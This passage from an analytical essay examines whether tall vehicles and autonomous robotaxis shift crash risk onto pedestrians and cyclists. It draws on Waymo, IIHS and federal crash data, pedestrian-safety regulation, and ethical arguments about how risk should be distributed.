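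Tyndall tested this with 3,375 US crashes from 2016 to 2021, each involving one vehicle and one pedestrian, and measured the vehicles' front ends from Canadian government records. The model adjusts for the vehicle's speed, the speed limit, darkness, weather, alcohol, and the age and sex of driver and pedestrian. A front end 10 cm higher was associated with 22 percent higher odds of the pedestrian dying, or about a 20 percent higher probability at the sample's average death rate. When Tyndall put height, weight and body type into the same model, only height remained statistically significant of the three. For children, the increase in odds per 10 cm was 81 percent, but that estimate rests on only 411 crashes.

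The adjustments make a large difference to some of these results. Pedestrians hit by compact SUVs died in 8.8 percent of crashes, compared with 8.5 percent for cars. Compact SUVs appeared 63 percent more dangerous only after Tyndall adjusted for the circumstances of the crashes. Light trucks hit people at lower speeds on average (21.1 mph versus 23.5 mph), and Tyndall suggests that some drivers may slow down because they know their vehicle is dangerous. Without the adjustment for speed, the effect of vehicle size shrinks by about 15 percent. Police officers estimated the speeds, and Tyndall dropped about three-quarters of the original 13,783 crashes for lack of data. Still, the result held under most other combinations of adjustments that Tyndall tried.

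IIHS reached a similar conclusion by measuring vehicles from photographs. *The association between passenger-vehicle front-end profiles and pedestrian injury severity* covers 2,958 combinations of make, series and model year, and finds that pedestrians hit by tall front ends were about 45 percent more likely to die than those hit by low, sloping ones. The evidence on injuries is less consistent. *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians*, a smaller IIHS study of 202 crashes, finds that a pickup of median height had a 62 percent chance of causing serious injury at 27 mph, compared with 30 percent for a median car, but finds no statistically significant effect on deaths. Tyndall found no increase in serious injuries among pedestrians who survived, perhaps because police reports describe injuries only in broad categories.

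A *New York Times* investigation in June 2026, which Carscoops summarises, estimated that around 3,000 fewer pedestrians would have died between 2016 and 2024 if hood heights had stayed at early-2000s levels. That is 200 to 400 deaths a year, or about 10 percent of the recent increase in pedestrian deaths. Tyndall estimated that capping front ends at 1.25 metres would prevent 509 deaths a year, or 293 if drivers of the lower vehicles went faster. Taller vehicles appear to have caused an absolute risk shift, but most of the rise in pedestrian deaths must have other causes.

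### Rules and ratings that looked inside the car

For decades, the US government's consumer ratings measured only how well a car protected its occupants. The New Car Assessment Program dates from 1978. It began frontal crash tests in 1979 and added tests for side impacts in 1996, rollovers from 2000 and side collisions with a pole in 2011 (NHTSA, 2025). A car could earn the top score even if its hood was high enough to hit pedestrians in the chest.

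Some safety rules have increased the risk to people outside the car. A 2009 standard required roofs to withstand three times the vehicle's weight, to protect occupants in a rollover. Many carmakers met it by thickening the pillars beside the windshield, which widened the driver's blind spots. According to Carscoops, the Chevrolet Silverado's blind zone nearly doubled over two decades and the Ford F-150's grew by about 25 percent, although thicker pillars caused only part of the increase.

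Europe began testing for harm to pedestrians much earlier. EU law requires new models to pass pedestrian impact tests, under the same legislation that governs bull bars. The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) publishes pedestrian scores for consumers. The United Nations has a comparable standard, Global Technical Regulation No. 9, which NHTSA (2024) helped develop and many countries have adopted. Carscoops notes that most other wealthy countries have not had a similar rise in pedestrian deaths. The tests may be part of the reason, but Europeans also drive smaller vehicles on different roads, so the comparison can't show how much the tests helped.

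In September 2024, NHTSA (2024) proposed a US safety standard based on the UN regulation. Testers would fire dummy heads, from child to adult size, at the hoods of cars, SUVs and pickups, and the hoods would have to cushion the blow. NHTSA estimated that the standard would save 67 lives a year, far fewer than Tyndall's figure for a height cap. A softer hood also doesn't change where a tall truck first hits somebody. FR Tracker (2024), a website that follows US rulemaking, listed no final rule in early 2026. *The Department of Transportation's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, says the department is speeding up rules for autonomous vehicles and giving most others lower priority. Sidley's summary of major pending rules doesn't mention pedestrian head protection.

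The ratings have changed more. In November 2024, NHTSA (2024) decided to add pedestrian protection to them from the 2026 model year, using most of Euro NCAP's methods. A group representing nearly all major carmakers then complained that the agency had not published its test procedures (Insurance Journal, 2025), and NHTSA (2025) postponed the change by a year. The first results appeared on 18 September 2026. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results* reports that 102 models from 10 manufacturers passed tests of head, upper-leg and lower-leg impacts. Each model's page now shows whether it passed or failed, or whether its results are pending or have not been submitted. In 2026, NHTSA also asked for comments on a possible rating for automatic braking that avoids pedestrians when a car reverses.

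A vehicle can pass and still be more dangerous to pedestrians than a low car. IIHS (2023) objected when the plan was still a proposal that the tests would not assess the tendency of high front ends to throw people to the ground. IIHS's own 2026 Top Safety Pick award has a similar gap, since it requires a good or acceptable score for automatic braking that detects pedestrians but sets no requirement for the shape of the front end (IIHS, 2026). Carmakers argue that such braking reduces crashes. This is true when the braking works, but if it fails, the hood is just as dangerous to the pedestrian.

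### How far the comparison goes

In a crash, a heavy truck's weight shifts risk from its occupants to other road users, whether or not anyone intended it. Autonomous driving software can protect both sides by avoiding the collision, so manufacturers less often have to choose between them. In the Munich simulations, even the selfish planner did less harm to third parties than the standard one. However, a company that puts its software in a tall, heavy vehicle will still impose the same physical risks on others whenever the software fails to prevent a crash.

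Manufacturers can also change driving software faster than vehicle bodies. Nobody can lower the hoods of trucks already on the road, which can stay in use for more than a decade. But a company can update the driving software across its fleet all at once, whether to correct a problem or to reduce the room its vehicles leave cyclists.

Truck sales are poor evidence of how much people will pay to be safe at others' expense, because buyers had many other reasons to choose a truck. Raifman and colleagues describe how US fuel-economy rules favoured trucks. In 1985, cars had to average 27.5 miles per gallon and trucks only 19.5, and a tax on inefficient cars exempted SUVs, minivans and pickups. Chrysler brought out truck-based minivans in 1984 to take advantage of the looser standard. Large vehicles were also comfortable and roomy. Since Monfort found that extra weight above 4,000 pounds added hardly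 any protection, people who buy a very heavy pickup to be safe are mostly paying for a feeling of safety. A robotaxi company could sell that feeling too, for instance with a tall cabin or by keeping well away from trucks.

The history of ordinary cars is mainly evidence of what competition fails to prevent. For decades, manufacturers sold vehicles that were more dangerous to people outside them, without needing to intend any harm, and enough customers kept buying. In 2009, carmakers began to fix the mismatch that killed people in other cars, 17 years before the first US pedestrian ratings. That may be because people in other cars also buy cars, while pedestrians may not, or because the mismatch was easier to fix. This history doesn't make it likely that a company will program its vehicles to sacrifice pedestrians, and the seven-to-one ratio for heavy pickups can't be applied to software.

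A smaller shift could plausibly go unnoticed for a long time. To link hood height to deaths, researchers needed thousands of crash records and the dimensions of each vehicle. Tyndall had to get the dimensions from Canada because no US source was easy to match to the crash data. No government publishes a comparable table of how much room each company's software leaves a cyclist.

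## Are people outside today's autonomous vehicles safer or less safe?

Since June 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required the makers and operators of autonomous vehicles, and of cars with driver assistance, to report certain crashes in the US, as Espeland (2026) describes in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*. In an April letter to NHTSA, IIHS (2026) called the order the only national crash-reporting requirement for such vehicles.

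The order doesn't require companies to report how far their vehicles drive, and without that number nobody can tell whether seven injured pedestrians are many or few. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but its American competitors publish little or none, so almost everything known about autonomous vehicles' crash rates is about Waymo.

### Waymo's own comparison

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers the 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver by January 2025. The peer-reviewed study is one of Waymo's own safety publications. It compares the cars' crash rates with human rates based on police reports and mileage estimates for the same places and the same kinds of road and vehicle. Of the 11 crash types studied, the pedestrian, cyclist and motorcycle categories each had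 a statistically significant reduction in injury crashes, and no type had a statistically significant increase. The largest reduction came from collisions between vehicles at junctions, where Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 96 percent lower than the human rate.

Waymo (2026) reported that, over more than 220 million miles up to the end of March 2026, its vehicles had 93 percent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers would have had, 84 percent fewer with cyclists, 84 percent fewer with motorcyclists and 82 percent fewer overall. Waymo also gives each reduction as a number of crashes, so the underlying counts can be estimated. For pedestrians, if the reduction of 76 crashes is 93 percent of what human drivers would have had, they would have had about 82 and Waymo had about 6. The table repeats this calculation for the other groups and adds Waymo's newest figures, which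 cover 271.3 million miles up to the end of June 2026.

| Injury crashes involving | Human drivers, to March (expected) | Waymo, to March | Human drivers, to June (expected) | Waymo, to June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 82 | 6 | 93 | 7 |
| Cyclists | 57 | 9 | 65 | 9 |
| Motorcyclists | 38 | 6 | 43 | 8 |
| None of these | 685 | 134 | 823 | 159 |
| Total | 862 | 155 | 1,024 | 183 |

In the March figures, vulnerable road users, meaning people on foot or on two wheels, are involved in 21 percent of the injury crashes expected of human drivers but only 14 percent of Waymo's. The June shares are 20 and 13 percent. If a company made its passengers safer at the expense of vulnerable road users, that share would rise. If vulnerable road users had gained only as much as everyone else by June, Waymo would have had about 39 injury crashes with them instead of 24, a difference that chance is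 unlikely to explain. An earlier edition of Waymo's figures shows a similar gap, with 22 percent for human drivers and 15 percent for Waymo, but the editions overlap because each includes all previous miles.

The weak point is that the number of crashes expected of human drivers is an estimate. About 32 percent of US injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo's researchers scale up the human figures to compensate. Without that correction, the expected number of pedestrian crashes to June would fall from 93 to 63. The reduction would still be 89 percent for pedestrians, 80 percent for cyclists and 73 percent for motorcyclists.

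The researchers also weight human crash rates by where Waymo's cars drive, because dense districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones. They can't adjust for time of day, even though crash rates are generally higher late at night, because the mileage estimates are annual averages.

### An independent count

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, made their own comparison for IIHS, starting with 1,692 federal crash records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents, of which 736 were usable crashes on public roads with the software driving. The researchers then read the company's description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved Waymo cars without a human driver.

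Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. The rate of police-reportable crashes was lower by 76 percent in Phoenix, 71 percent in Los Angeles and 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 percent higher, but Waymo had only two such crashes there in about half a million miles. The San Francisco figure probably understates Waymo's advantage, because the human rate covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove mainly within the city.

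For vulnerable road users, the paper's results look quite different from Waymo's. The expected numbers below apply its human crash rates to Waymo's mileage.

| Police-reportable crashes involving | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Waymo's rate divided by the human rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 1 | 4.2 | 0.24 (0.03 to 1.69) |
| Cyclists | 3 | 2.5 | 1.19 (0.38 to 3.69) |
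| Motorcyclists | 1 | 2.5 | 0.40 (0.06 to 2.81) |
| All crashes | 64 | 203 | 0.32 (0.25 to 0.40) |

For these three groups together, Waymo had 5 crashes where human drivers would have had about 9, a reduction of 46 percent, compared with 68 percent for all crashes. Five crashes are too few to show that vulnerable road users gained less than everyone else, which would be the reverse of what Waymo's data suggest. Even if their risk had fallen by 68 percent, there would be a nearly one in five chance of seeing 5 or more crashes.

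The two sources also use very different human crash rates. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers have 0.08 police-reported crashes with pedestrians per million miles. Waymo's benchmark is 0.34 injury crashes per million miles, about four times as high. Waymo's figure includes unreported crashes and gives more weight to dense districts, while Teoh and colleagues' figure includes suburbs where few people walk.

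At the lower IIHS rates, human drivers would have had 23 crashes with pedestrians, 14 with cyclists and 14 with motorcyclists over the 271.3 million miles in Waymo's newest results. Waymo had 7, 9 and 8 injury crashes with these groups. On this benchmark, the reductions shrink to 69 percent for pedestrians, 34 percent for cyclists and 42 percent for motorcyclists, and the last two could be due to chance. The comparison is rough because police also record some crashes that injure nobody, but it mostly works against Waymo, whose cars drive where there are more people to hit. Pedestrians are much safer by either benchmark. Cyclists and motorcyclists are probably safer too, but the exact percentages are unreliable.

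Part of Waymo's advantage may come from the roads it uses. Nearly half of its crashes in the IIHS study happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. Freeways don't distort the comparison, because the researchers excluded them for both Waymo and human drivers.

Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which the insurer Swiss Re led in collaboration with the company. It found 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo's vehicles than for human-driven cars in general, and 90 percent fewer than for recent models. These claims are against the vehicle's liability insurance, so they mainly reflect harm to other people. However, a pedestrian whom the law blames for a crash may never claim, so insurance data are a poor way to detect a design that does too little to protect people who cross in the wrong place.

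### Problems with the federal reports

IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, as saying that the present reporting system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". Until an amendment took effect in June 2025, companies had to report trivial events, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot. Some crash descriptions are entirely redacted, and others use vague terms such as "minor damage". Teoh and colleagues want companies to report mileage by month and location, which regulators could also use to hold companies to a standard.

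A more basic problem for working out who bears the risk is that the reports record only the worst injury in each crash, not how many people were injured. When two cars collide, a researcher often can't tell from the severity field whether the injured person was in the autonomous vehicle or the other one. Crash categories can also hide collisions with cyclists. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), an early comparison of Waymo, its competitor Cruise and human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, gives pedestrians their own category but counts collisions with cyclists and scooter riders as "Multiple Vehicle Collision".

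The companies also write the descriptions themselves. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to read them and checked its answers against the separate fields that record where the vehicles touched. Those fields showed that the autonomous vehicle had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model's answers matched in only 7 of them. Jang attributes the mismatches to the companies' framing of the crashes. The IIHS researchers, who read the same kind of text, may have been less influenced by the framing, but they had no other account of most crashes.

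Their judgments matter especially for crashes with pedestrians. Of the 39 crashes in which an autonomous vehicle and a pedestrian made contact, they considered only 6 serious enough for a police report. For example, they generally assumed that nobody would have called the police if someone complained of pain but left the scene. Jang, by contrast, instructed the language model to treat any collision with a pedestrian or cyclist as reportable.

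Across all companies, including test vehicles with a human supervisor, 20 of the 159 possibly reportable crashes involved a pedestrian, a cyclist, a motorcyclist or someone on a scooter or similar device. The autonomous vehicle struck the other road user in only 3 of these, but Teoh and colleagues judged it the likely or possible main contributor in 6 (30 percent), compared with 17 of the other 139 crashes (12 percent). The numbers are small, but they suggest that autonomous vehicles were more often to blame in crashes with vulnerable road users than in crashes with other cars, most of which human drivers caused by running into them.

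### Empty cars

A human-driven car always has someone in it, but a robotaxi often drives to its next customer empty. If it crashes on the way, there is no passenger in it to injure, however badly it drove. Jang finds that 52 percent of driverless crashes involved an empty vehicle, and the figure for Waymo in the IIHS study is 48 percent.

Jang compared 167 driverless crashes with crashes involving human drivers. Someone was injured in 66 percent of the human drivers' crashes and 28 percent of the driverless ones. Among the driverless crashes, the injury rate was 44 percent when the vehicle was occupied and 14 percent when it was empty. Comparing only occupied vehicles shrinks the gap between human and driverless crashes by about 42 percent. This correction is approximate because occupied trips may differ from empty ones in route, time and speed.

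Empty cars make autonomous vehicles look safer for their passengers than they are. Empty cars affect the pedestrian figures much less, because a car that hits a pedestrian usually injures the pedestrian whether or not anyone is riding in it. So they can't explain why a lower share of Waymo's injury crashes involve vulnerable road users. If every Waymo had carried a passenger, there would probably have been more injury crashes between vehicles, and that share would have been even lower.

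Empty trips add risk for people outside the vehicle. If half of Waymo's miles were empty, as about half of its crashes involve empty cars, every mile with a passenger would involve two miles of driving. Pedestrian injury crashes per mile with a passenger would be about 15 percent of the human rate instead of 7.5 percent. That is still a large improvement, and human ride-hail drivers also travel empty between fares. *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (Fitzgerald, 2026) cites a report that Waymos spend nearly 15 percent more time driving empty than Uber and Lyft cars do.

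In response to the worry about extra traffic, Waymo says total mileage would have to rise by more than 80 percent to cancel out its safety gains. This understates its case, because with 82 percent fewer injury crashes per mile, its cars would have to drive more than five times as far as the human-driven cars they replaced to be in as many such crashes.

### Passengers and people in other cars

Waymo uses airbag data to show that empty cars don't account for its results, since airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car. Crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed were 82 percent less frequent for Waymo's cars than for human drivers. Waymo also reports the rate for airbags in its own cars, and subtracting that from the any-vehicle rate allows a rough comparison between people inside Waymos and people in the vehicles Waymos crash with.

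| Crashes per million miles in which an airbag deployed | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the vehicle itself | 1.06 | 0.05 | 95% |
| Only in another vehicle | 0.55 | 0.24 | 56% |

This comparison comes closest in Waymo's data to showing passengers protected at the expense of other road users. Both groups are safer than they would be with human drivers, so risk has not shifted from one to the other in absolute terms, but people inside Waymos gained much more than people in other vehicles.

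The most likely reason is that Waymos seldom run into anybody. Front airbags protect the people in a car that hits something, and a driver who runs into the back of a Waymo may set off their own airbag but not the Waymo's. In the IIHS study, Waymos rear-ended other vehicles at a rate 91 percent lower than human drivers did, but they were rear-ended at a rate only 40 percent lower. The 40 percent reduction could be due to chance. In Waymo's data to June, front-to-rear collisions account for 34 of about 80 airbag crashes and 88 of the 183 injury crashes.

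It is harder to tell whether Waymo's driving contributes to these collisions. If its cars brake more abruptly than the drivers behind expect, they protect their passengers and the people ahead partly at the expense of those drivers, but not if the crashes happen because the drivers behind are distracted, for example by a phone. Jang found no sign in the federal data that abrupt braking was distorting the rear-end results, but the check was indirect. It showed that autonomous vehicles in rear-end crashes were stationary at impact no more often than human-driven ones. Neither Waymo nor IIHS found that drivers rear-end Waymos more often than they rear-end human-driven cars.

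### Deaths and serious injuries

Injury crashes range from sore necks to deaths, and pedestrians are more likely than people in cars to suffer the worst outcomes. Waymo reports 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, or about 3 instead of 58. It doesn't break this figure down by type of road user, and three crashes would be too few for a useful breakdown.

Waymo publishes no separate fatality rate because it considers its mileage too small. Human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have had about six over the distance Waymo's cars had driven by June, and only some of those would have killed a pedestrian or cyclist. The fleet would need to drive several times as far before anyone could compare deaths inside its cars with deaths outside.

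### What Tesla counts as a major collision

Airbag deployments are useless for measuring harm to pedestrians. A car barely slows down when it hits someone on foot, so the impact normally doesn't trigger an airbag. Waymo's list of airbag crashes by type has no row for pedestrians or cyclists.

Tesla's main safety figure for Full Self-Driving, its driver assistance system, is the rate of "major collisions". According to Villpress' *Tesla Publishes Most Detailed Safety Data Yet*, these are crashes in which an airbag or another irreversible restraint deploys. Tesla counts a crash if the system was active at any time in the five seconds before it. On this measure, drivers using the system have a major collision every 2.9 million miles, compared with every 505,000 miles for the average US driver.

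Tesla estimated the average driver's rate from a federal sample of crashes after which at least one car was towed. This leaves out many crashes with pedestrians, because the car can still be driven away. Tesla chose not to use the federal database of fatal crashes, noting that it includes some "non-deployment or difficult-to-detect incidents involving certain object types". Tesla doesn't say which types it means, but pedestrians are an obvious candidate.

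A car could therefore kill more pedestrians and still do better on Tesla's main measure. These figures provide no evidence either way on whether Teslas do. The engineer Philip Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, argues that the published claims have so many holes that "we can conclude nothing useful" from them. The record also reflects the actions of the humans who supervise the system.

Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of safety studies, reports 793,000 test miles in eight European countries without a major or minor collision caused by the system's performance. That distance is too short to show much about the risk to people outside the car. Even at the high rate in Waymo's benchmark for American cities, human drivers would average only about 0.27 injury crashes with pedestrians over the same distance.

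### Incidents that the averages leave out

Waymo's good record doesn't extend to other companies. In 2023 a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. Fitzgerald writes that the robotaxi dragged her 20 feet, and Teoh and colleagues think the dragging probably added to her injuries. Cruise later agreed to a consent order with NHTSA because it had failed to report the crash fully. It stopped running cars without human drivers in October 2023, and its robotaxi service no longer exists.

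Dragging a pedestrian does not make passengers safer, so this looks like a defect rather than a design that puts passengers first. The incomplete report is more relevant to whether risk is shifted to people outside the vehicle, because almost all the evidence about harm to them comes from the companies. In this case, a company withheld some of the evidence about a seriously injured pedestrian.

Analyses of the federal data can also miss Cruise's crashes, because Waymo enters "none" as the driver of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Jang found that selecting only the crashes marked "none" from 2021 to 2024 yields 455 Waymo crashes and one other.

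In early 2026 a Waymo struck a nine-year-old child in a school zone in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, and the NTSB opened an investigation. The important questions for risk shifting are whether the car was going too fast for a street with children nearby and whether a slower approach would have prevented the collision. Waymo had only about seven injury crashes with pedestrians in all its miles up to June, so this crash adds one to a very small total.

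Crash rates leave out other dangers. Fitzgerald lists Waymos that passed school buses, parked in bike lanes and blocked emergency vehicles. If a car passes a stopped school bus and no child steps out, there is no crash to report, although the risk was real. If a cyclist moves out to go around a Waymo blocking a bike lane and another car hits them, Waymo's comparison excludes the crash because the Waymo touched nobody. Police data on human drivers also generally exclude vehicles that made no contact, so the comparison is fair. But it can't show whether a car avoids collisions by making other people swerve or brake.

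### A worse design could still beat human drivers

Fitzgerald mainly objects that human drivers set too low a standard. Teoh and colleagues also warn that a vehicle isn't "safe" just because it crashes less often than humans do, since the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be stricter, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover. Waymo has compared its software with a model of an attentive driver, but these crash rates don't include that comparison.

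Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers could reveal only an absolute shift, even if the human benchmark were perfect. For pedestrians, Waymo's record is strong evidence against an absolute shift. Finding a relative shift would require comparing Waymo's cars with a safer version of the same cars.

Suppose an update makes the cars more assertive at crossings and doubles the rate at which they injure pedestrians. Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week, so its injury crashes with pedestrians would rise from about five a year to about eleven. It might take a year to be fairly sure that the increase was not bad luck, and Waymo's main results combine all its software versions, which would hide the change for longer. The cars would still injure 85 percent fewer pedestrians than human drivers, down from 93 percent.

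Waymo evaluates each new software release before putting it on the road, so it may have evidence about how rejected versions would have treated pedestrians. Outsiders can't get this evidence from crash reports.

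## Can fewer deaths overall justify protecting some people less?

Waymo's airbag figures suggest that autonomous driving can make people on both sides of a crash safer but help those inside the autonomous car much more. More crash data won't settle whether that is acceptable. The arguments are easier to test in the invented city with 100 road deaths a year, because its figures are exact. With human drivers, 60 people die there in vehicles and 40 on foot or bicycle. Design A reduces these deaths to 30 and 20, and design B reduces them to 10 and 35. Design C reduces deaths in vehicles to 2 but raises deaths on foot or bicycle to 44.

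### The case for counting deaths

The argument for choosing B is that a death is equally bad whoever dies. When a regulator or manufacturer chooses a design, nobody can name the people it will save or kill, so the choice doesn't sacrifice any particular person. B leads to 45 deaths a year and A to 50. Choosing A because it is fairer therefore means accepting 50 more deaths over ten years.

Totals of expected deaths are unusually reliable in road traffic. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson generally criticizes deciding by totals, but in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004) he gives seat belts as a case where it makes sense. If the expected number of deaths in a region is 300 a year with compulsory belts and 400 with optional ones, making belts optional really will lead to about 100 more deaths each year, because chance evens out over so many crashes. He accepts that there is a case for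 regulating car safety equipment by expected harm alone.

Bhargava and Berkey argue in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* that if autonomous vehicles become as available, affordable and useful as ordinary cars and less dangerous to others, driving an ordinary car would be wrong for the same reason that driving drunk is wrong now. In their view, governments could then ban the sale of new ordinary cars. Hansson, Belin and Lundgren (2021) warn in *Self-Driving Vehicles* that a low tolerance for accidents caused by driverless vehicles may delay systems that would greatly reduce risk.

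The argument from totals gives manufacturers only limited support. It can justify choosing C over A or over today's traffic, but not over B, because C causes one more death a year than B. It also can't justify sacrificing pedestrians' lives to save passengers time, because it compares only deaths. Many people who think that saving five lives matters more than saving four deny that small benefits add up in the same way. In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, Kauppinen imagines a driver who must either risk permanently damaging a cyclist's arm or start a rockslide that will destroy a thousand people's parked cars. He thinks the driver should start the rockslide.

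The premise that nobody knows who will die also matters. In another of Hansson's examples, gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only available repairman, who has a 90 percent chance of dying, or release the gas and expose 10,000 neighbours to a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying each. Sending the repairman minimises expected deaths, at 0.9 instead of 10, but Hansson thinks a rational person might refuse to send him because it would be unfair to the repairman. No pedestrian in the invented city faces a risk close to 90 percent. Anyone who objects to B and C therefore has to explain what is wrong with adding a very small risk to each of many people's lives.

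### Risks that run in one direction

Cars can easily kill pedestrians, who pose little danger to people in cars. In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), the legal scholar George Fletcher bases a theory of accident law on this kind of asymmetry. He argues that two planes in the same airspace create a similar risk of collision for each other, so neither owner owes the other compensation unless somebody was negligent. But if a plane crashes into a house, in his view its owner owes the people inside compensation even if the flight was useful and everyone was careful, because they did nothing to endanger the plane.

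Fletcher calls both the risk to the house and the risk that motorists impose on pedestrians "nonreciprocal". He holds that everyone has a right to roughly the same security from risk. C looks bad by this standard, because it makes walking more dangerous although pedestrians have done nothing new to endanger passengers. B also makes security less equal, since it cuts deaths in vehicles by five-sixths but deaths among pedestrians and cyclists by only an eighth.

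But the risk is also nonreciprocal under A, as it is today. If the principle prohibited every nonreciprocal risk, it would prohibit cars. Fletcher avoids this result because his remedy is compensation. He writes that society may need an unequal distribution of risk, and that the law can tax a useful activity without forbidding it, by making those who engage in it compensate their victims. Someone who agreed with him could therefore accept B, and perhaps even C, if victims outside the car received full damages. This may be less than opponents of B hoped for. Damages are also a poor substitute for security when the harm is death, because the person who was harmed doesn't receive the money.

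In *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, Slavny (2024) finds no compelling moral reason to attach so much importance to nonreciprocity. He thinks it matters more how easily each side could have avoided the risk and who benefits from the activity. A pedestrian who crosses on a green light and one who runs out from behind a van without looking both pose little danger to a car's passengers, but the second could easily have avoided the collision, and most people would say that this weakens his claim to compensation. Fletcher says careless victims recover nothing because their carelessness makes the risks reciprocal again. That explanation works well for a careless driver, who endangers other drivers, but badly for a careless pedestrian.

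Fletcher himself admits that deciding which risks are of the same kind takes judgment. He asks, for example, whether the risks offset each other if one man drives a car and another rides a bicycle. The risks clearly offset each other between two autonomous cars of similar size with the same software, so neither car's passengers have a complaint. A small car that shares the road with a three-ton pickup is closer to the house under the flight path, because its passengers face more risk than they impose.

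### Who created the danger

Kauppinen starts with responsibility instead. In one of his cases, three students racing home from a party jump over a wall in front of a truck. The driver can't stop in time, so she can only hit them or steer onto the footpath, where a man is walking. Kauppinen thinks it would be wrong to steer towards the man, even though that would endanger one person rather than three, because the students' recklessness created the danger.

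He then replaces the students with three marathon runners who followed misleading signs off a closed course and into traffic. The runners could not have known they were doing anything risky, so their claims are as strong as the pedestrian's, and it is right to save the three of them over the one pedestrian. He counts a person as responsible only if they acted voluntarily, were in a position to know that the action carried a more than negligible risk of creating such a situation, and had an alternative that wasn't unreasonably burdensome.

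A careful owner who takes an autonomous car out for a Sunday trip meets these conditions, though the responsibility is slight, while a woman sunbathing in a park beside the road does not. Suppose the car goes out of control and must either hit her or crash into a ravine with its owner. The programmer has no special duty to either of them, so Kauppinen concludes that the owner should by default bear the larger share of the risk. Unlike a human driver, software could reflect the owner's slight responsibility with a lottery, for example by choosing the ravine four times out of five.

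Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014) argue that people whose autonomous cars crash did nothing wrong, because they behaved just like every other user and were merely unlucky. Kauppinen agrees that they deserve no blame. But somebody has to bear the harm, and he thinks it is fairer for it to fall on the person who chose to set a fast, heavy machine in motion. He also doubts that this asks too much of users, since they accept in advance only a very small chance of dying.

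This is a good argument against favouring passengers when the expected harm is equal, but it is harder to apply to A and B. In the ravine case, one person is in danger either way, so protecting the sunbather causes no additional deaths. Moving from B to A saves 15 pedestrians and cyclists a year but leads to 20 more deaths among people in vehicles. Kauppinen lets responsibility outweigh numbers in the case of the students, but they were reckless and most passengers are not. He does not say how heavily slight responsibility should weigh against the number of lives lost.

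Some passengers have no responsibility. A small child in the back seat didn't choose the trip, and a heart attack patient on the way to hospital had no reasonable alternative. Some pedestrians who die will have behaved like the three students. Kauppinen thinks present and near-future cars can't distinguish recklessness from bad luck in real time, and he treats this as a serious drawback of autonomous driving.

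He does not conclude that such cars must stay off the road. He quotes Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's view that no benefit to other people, however large, can justify violating someone's fundamental rights, and he points out that taking this literally would probably mean a long delay. If the troubling cases are rare enough and the gain in safety large enough, he thinks the moral risk might be acceptable. On that view, B might be acceptable. C is worse than B in both responsibility and total deaths, since it saves eight more people in vehicles but kills nine more outside them.

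### People who never ride

Passengers at least get a trip in return for the risk they run. Hansson starts from the idea that everyone has a presumptive right not to be exposed to risk by others, and looks for a rule for when other considerations can override it. Total benefits that outweigh the risk can't be enough, because one person could then be put at risk solely for another's gain. But if every risk had to benefit the person exposed to it, anyone could stop all car traffic, since a stranger's driving does nothing for the pedestrians it endangers.

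Hansson's solution is to let people exchange risks. You may endanger me by driving if I may do the same to you. The exchange can also be indirect, as when I live near a factory whose products you use and you live near one whose products I use. Similarly, someone who never rides in a car might benefit from deliveries and ambulances. Hansson also requires justice, because a society could have an upper class with safe jobs and a lower class with dangerous jobs that was only slightly better off than it would be outside society. Under his final rule, people may impose a risk on someone only if the risk is part of a fair system of shared risk-taking that also benefits that person.

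Defenders of B can best reply by appealing to the idea of exchange, since most people are passengers at some times and pedestrians at others. If the city had a million residents who all had the same travel habits, each would have a 100 in a million chance of dying on the road this year. Design A would lower that chance to 50 in a million, B to 45 and C to 46. Everyone would be safest under B, because they would gain more safety as passengers than they lost as pedestrians.

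This reply fails if some people rarely travel by car. Suppose 200,000 of the million residents never travel by car and account for half of pedestrian and cyclist deaths under every design. The other 800,000 both travel by car and walk.

| Invented example: chance of dying on the road in a year, per million | People who ride and walk | People who never ride |
|---|---|---|
| Today, human drivers | 100 | 100 |
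| Design A | 50 | 50 |
| Design B | 34 | 88 |
| Design C | 30 | 110 |

The two groups start out equally safe. Under B, both gain, but people who never ride gain only about a fifth as much as the rest. Under C, people who never ride lose, so C isn't to their advantage, at least compared with today's traffic. B is to their advantage, but it looks rather like Hansson's two-class society, in which the worse-off group gets only a small part of the benefit.

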